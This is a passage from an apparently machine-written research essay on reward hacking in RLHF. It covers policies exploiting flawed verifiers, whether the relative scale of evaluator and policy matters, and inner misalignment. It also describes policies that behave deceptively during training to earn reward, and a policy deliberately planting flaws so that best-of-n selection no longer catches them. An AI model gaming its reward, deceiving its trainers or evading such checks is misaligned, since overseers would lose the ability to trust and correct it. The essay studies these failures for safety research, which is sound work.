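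Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The sufficiency check did so 21% of the time. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision preferred the worse one about half the time. The policy exploited this verifier less, however, because almost every answer got full marks and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. In the original experiments, verifiers that tended to overrate explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to underrate them, for a given rate of wrong preferences. The difference was in the same direction in later runs, but its size remained uncertain.

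The optimizer was the same in these comparisons, so its strength relative to the verifier's size can't explain the results. They depended on whether the verifier overrated something the policy could easily do. The sufficiency check was also wrong by design, which makes it a misspecified objective in the ordinary sense, even though the true goal was known. Arunkumar and colleagues used only small policies of similar size. Researchers could use the same task to test the effect of relative scale by keeping a flawed verifier and varying the size of the policy, since the true reward of every answer would be known.

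### Parts that are trained alike

Adam Shimi objected that the parts of a system need not differ much in power. He is right that developers can often match them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, uses a reward model the same size as the policy in every experiment, with sizes from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters.

But equal size doesn't guarantee a safe balance, as the decline of Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy shows. If only the policy keeps learning, an evaluator that is good enough at step 100 may no longer be good enough at step 400.

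Shimi's objection is strongest for adversarial training, in which both sides keep learning. Even there, one side's task can be much harder than the other's. An attacker needs to find only one weakness, so a defender has to remove them all. This may be why the defenders in the Go experiments kept losing to new attackers.

Shimi also suggested that robustness to scaling up depends on whether a design breaks in the limit of optimality. This points to a better reason for doubting that relative scale is fundamental. A frozen evaluator can be treated as part of the objective, so if a stronger optimizer exploits it, the design has just failed to scale up. Relative scale is a useful addition mainly when developers can also improve the evaluator, because they then have to decide how much better it must be for a stronger optimizer.

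### When the policy has its own goal

Both standard pairs can fail even if the policy has no goal of its own, because selection alone can favor overrated answers. A policy that has learned a habit of writing lists may not represent high scores, or anything else, as a goal.

Ngo defines a policy's goals as internal representations of outcomes that are closely related to the policy's estimates of their value. A policy without goals in this sense is neither aligned nor misaligned. The system that contains it can still produce bad results, but "inner misalignment" would be the wrong name for them.

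Inner misalignment would occur if training gave the policy a goal that differed from the training objective. Suppose a policy learned to pursue long answers for their own sake, and developers then used it for a task where the original reward model gives long answers low scores. If the policy kept writing long answers, it would fail by the standards of both human judgment and the reward model, so the failure would be inner whichever of the two counted as the objective.

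A grader-optimizer is a less clear case. It optimizes for exactly what the reward model rewards, so it is misaligned with human judgment but not with the reward model's output.

Ngo also considers policies that continue to learn after release. If new rewards quickly remove a bad behavior, he would blame the choice of rewards. If the behavior persists after many corrections, the cause may be goals that the policy acquired earlier. He treats this as a matter of degree, with no natural boundary between ten corrections and 100,000. A policy that keeps writing lists after a few updates from a better reward model may only need more practice writing without them.

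A policy with its own goals could also cause harm without any overoptimization. In Shah's second scenario, every reward during training is correct. The proxy and gold rewards would rise together, and neither a better evaluator nor less optimization pressure would reveal the problem. Ngo argues that policies with many different misaligned goals could earn as much reward as aligned ones by behaving deceptively during training.

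Such a policy would also make a low n less effective as a safeguard. In the rare-flaw example, one output in 1,000 is flawed by accident, so a batch of ten contains a flaw 1% of the time. If the policy deliberately put the flaw in one output in ten, a batch of ten would contain it 65% of the time. Even a single sample, with no selection, would be flawed 10% of the time.
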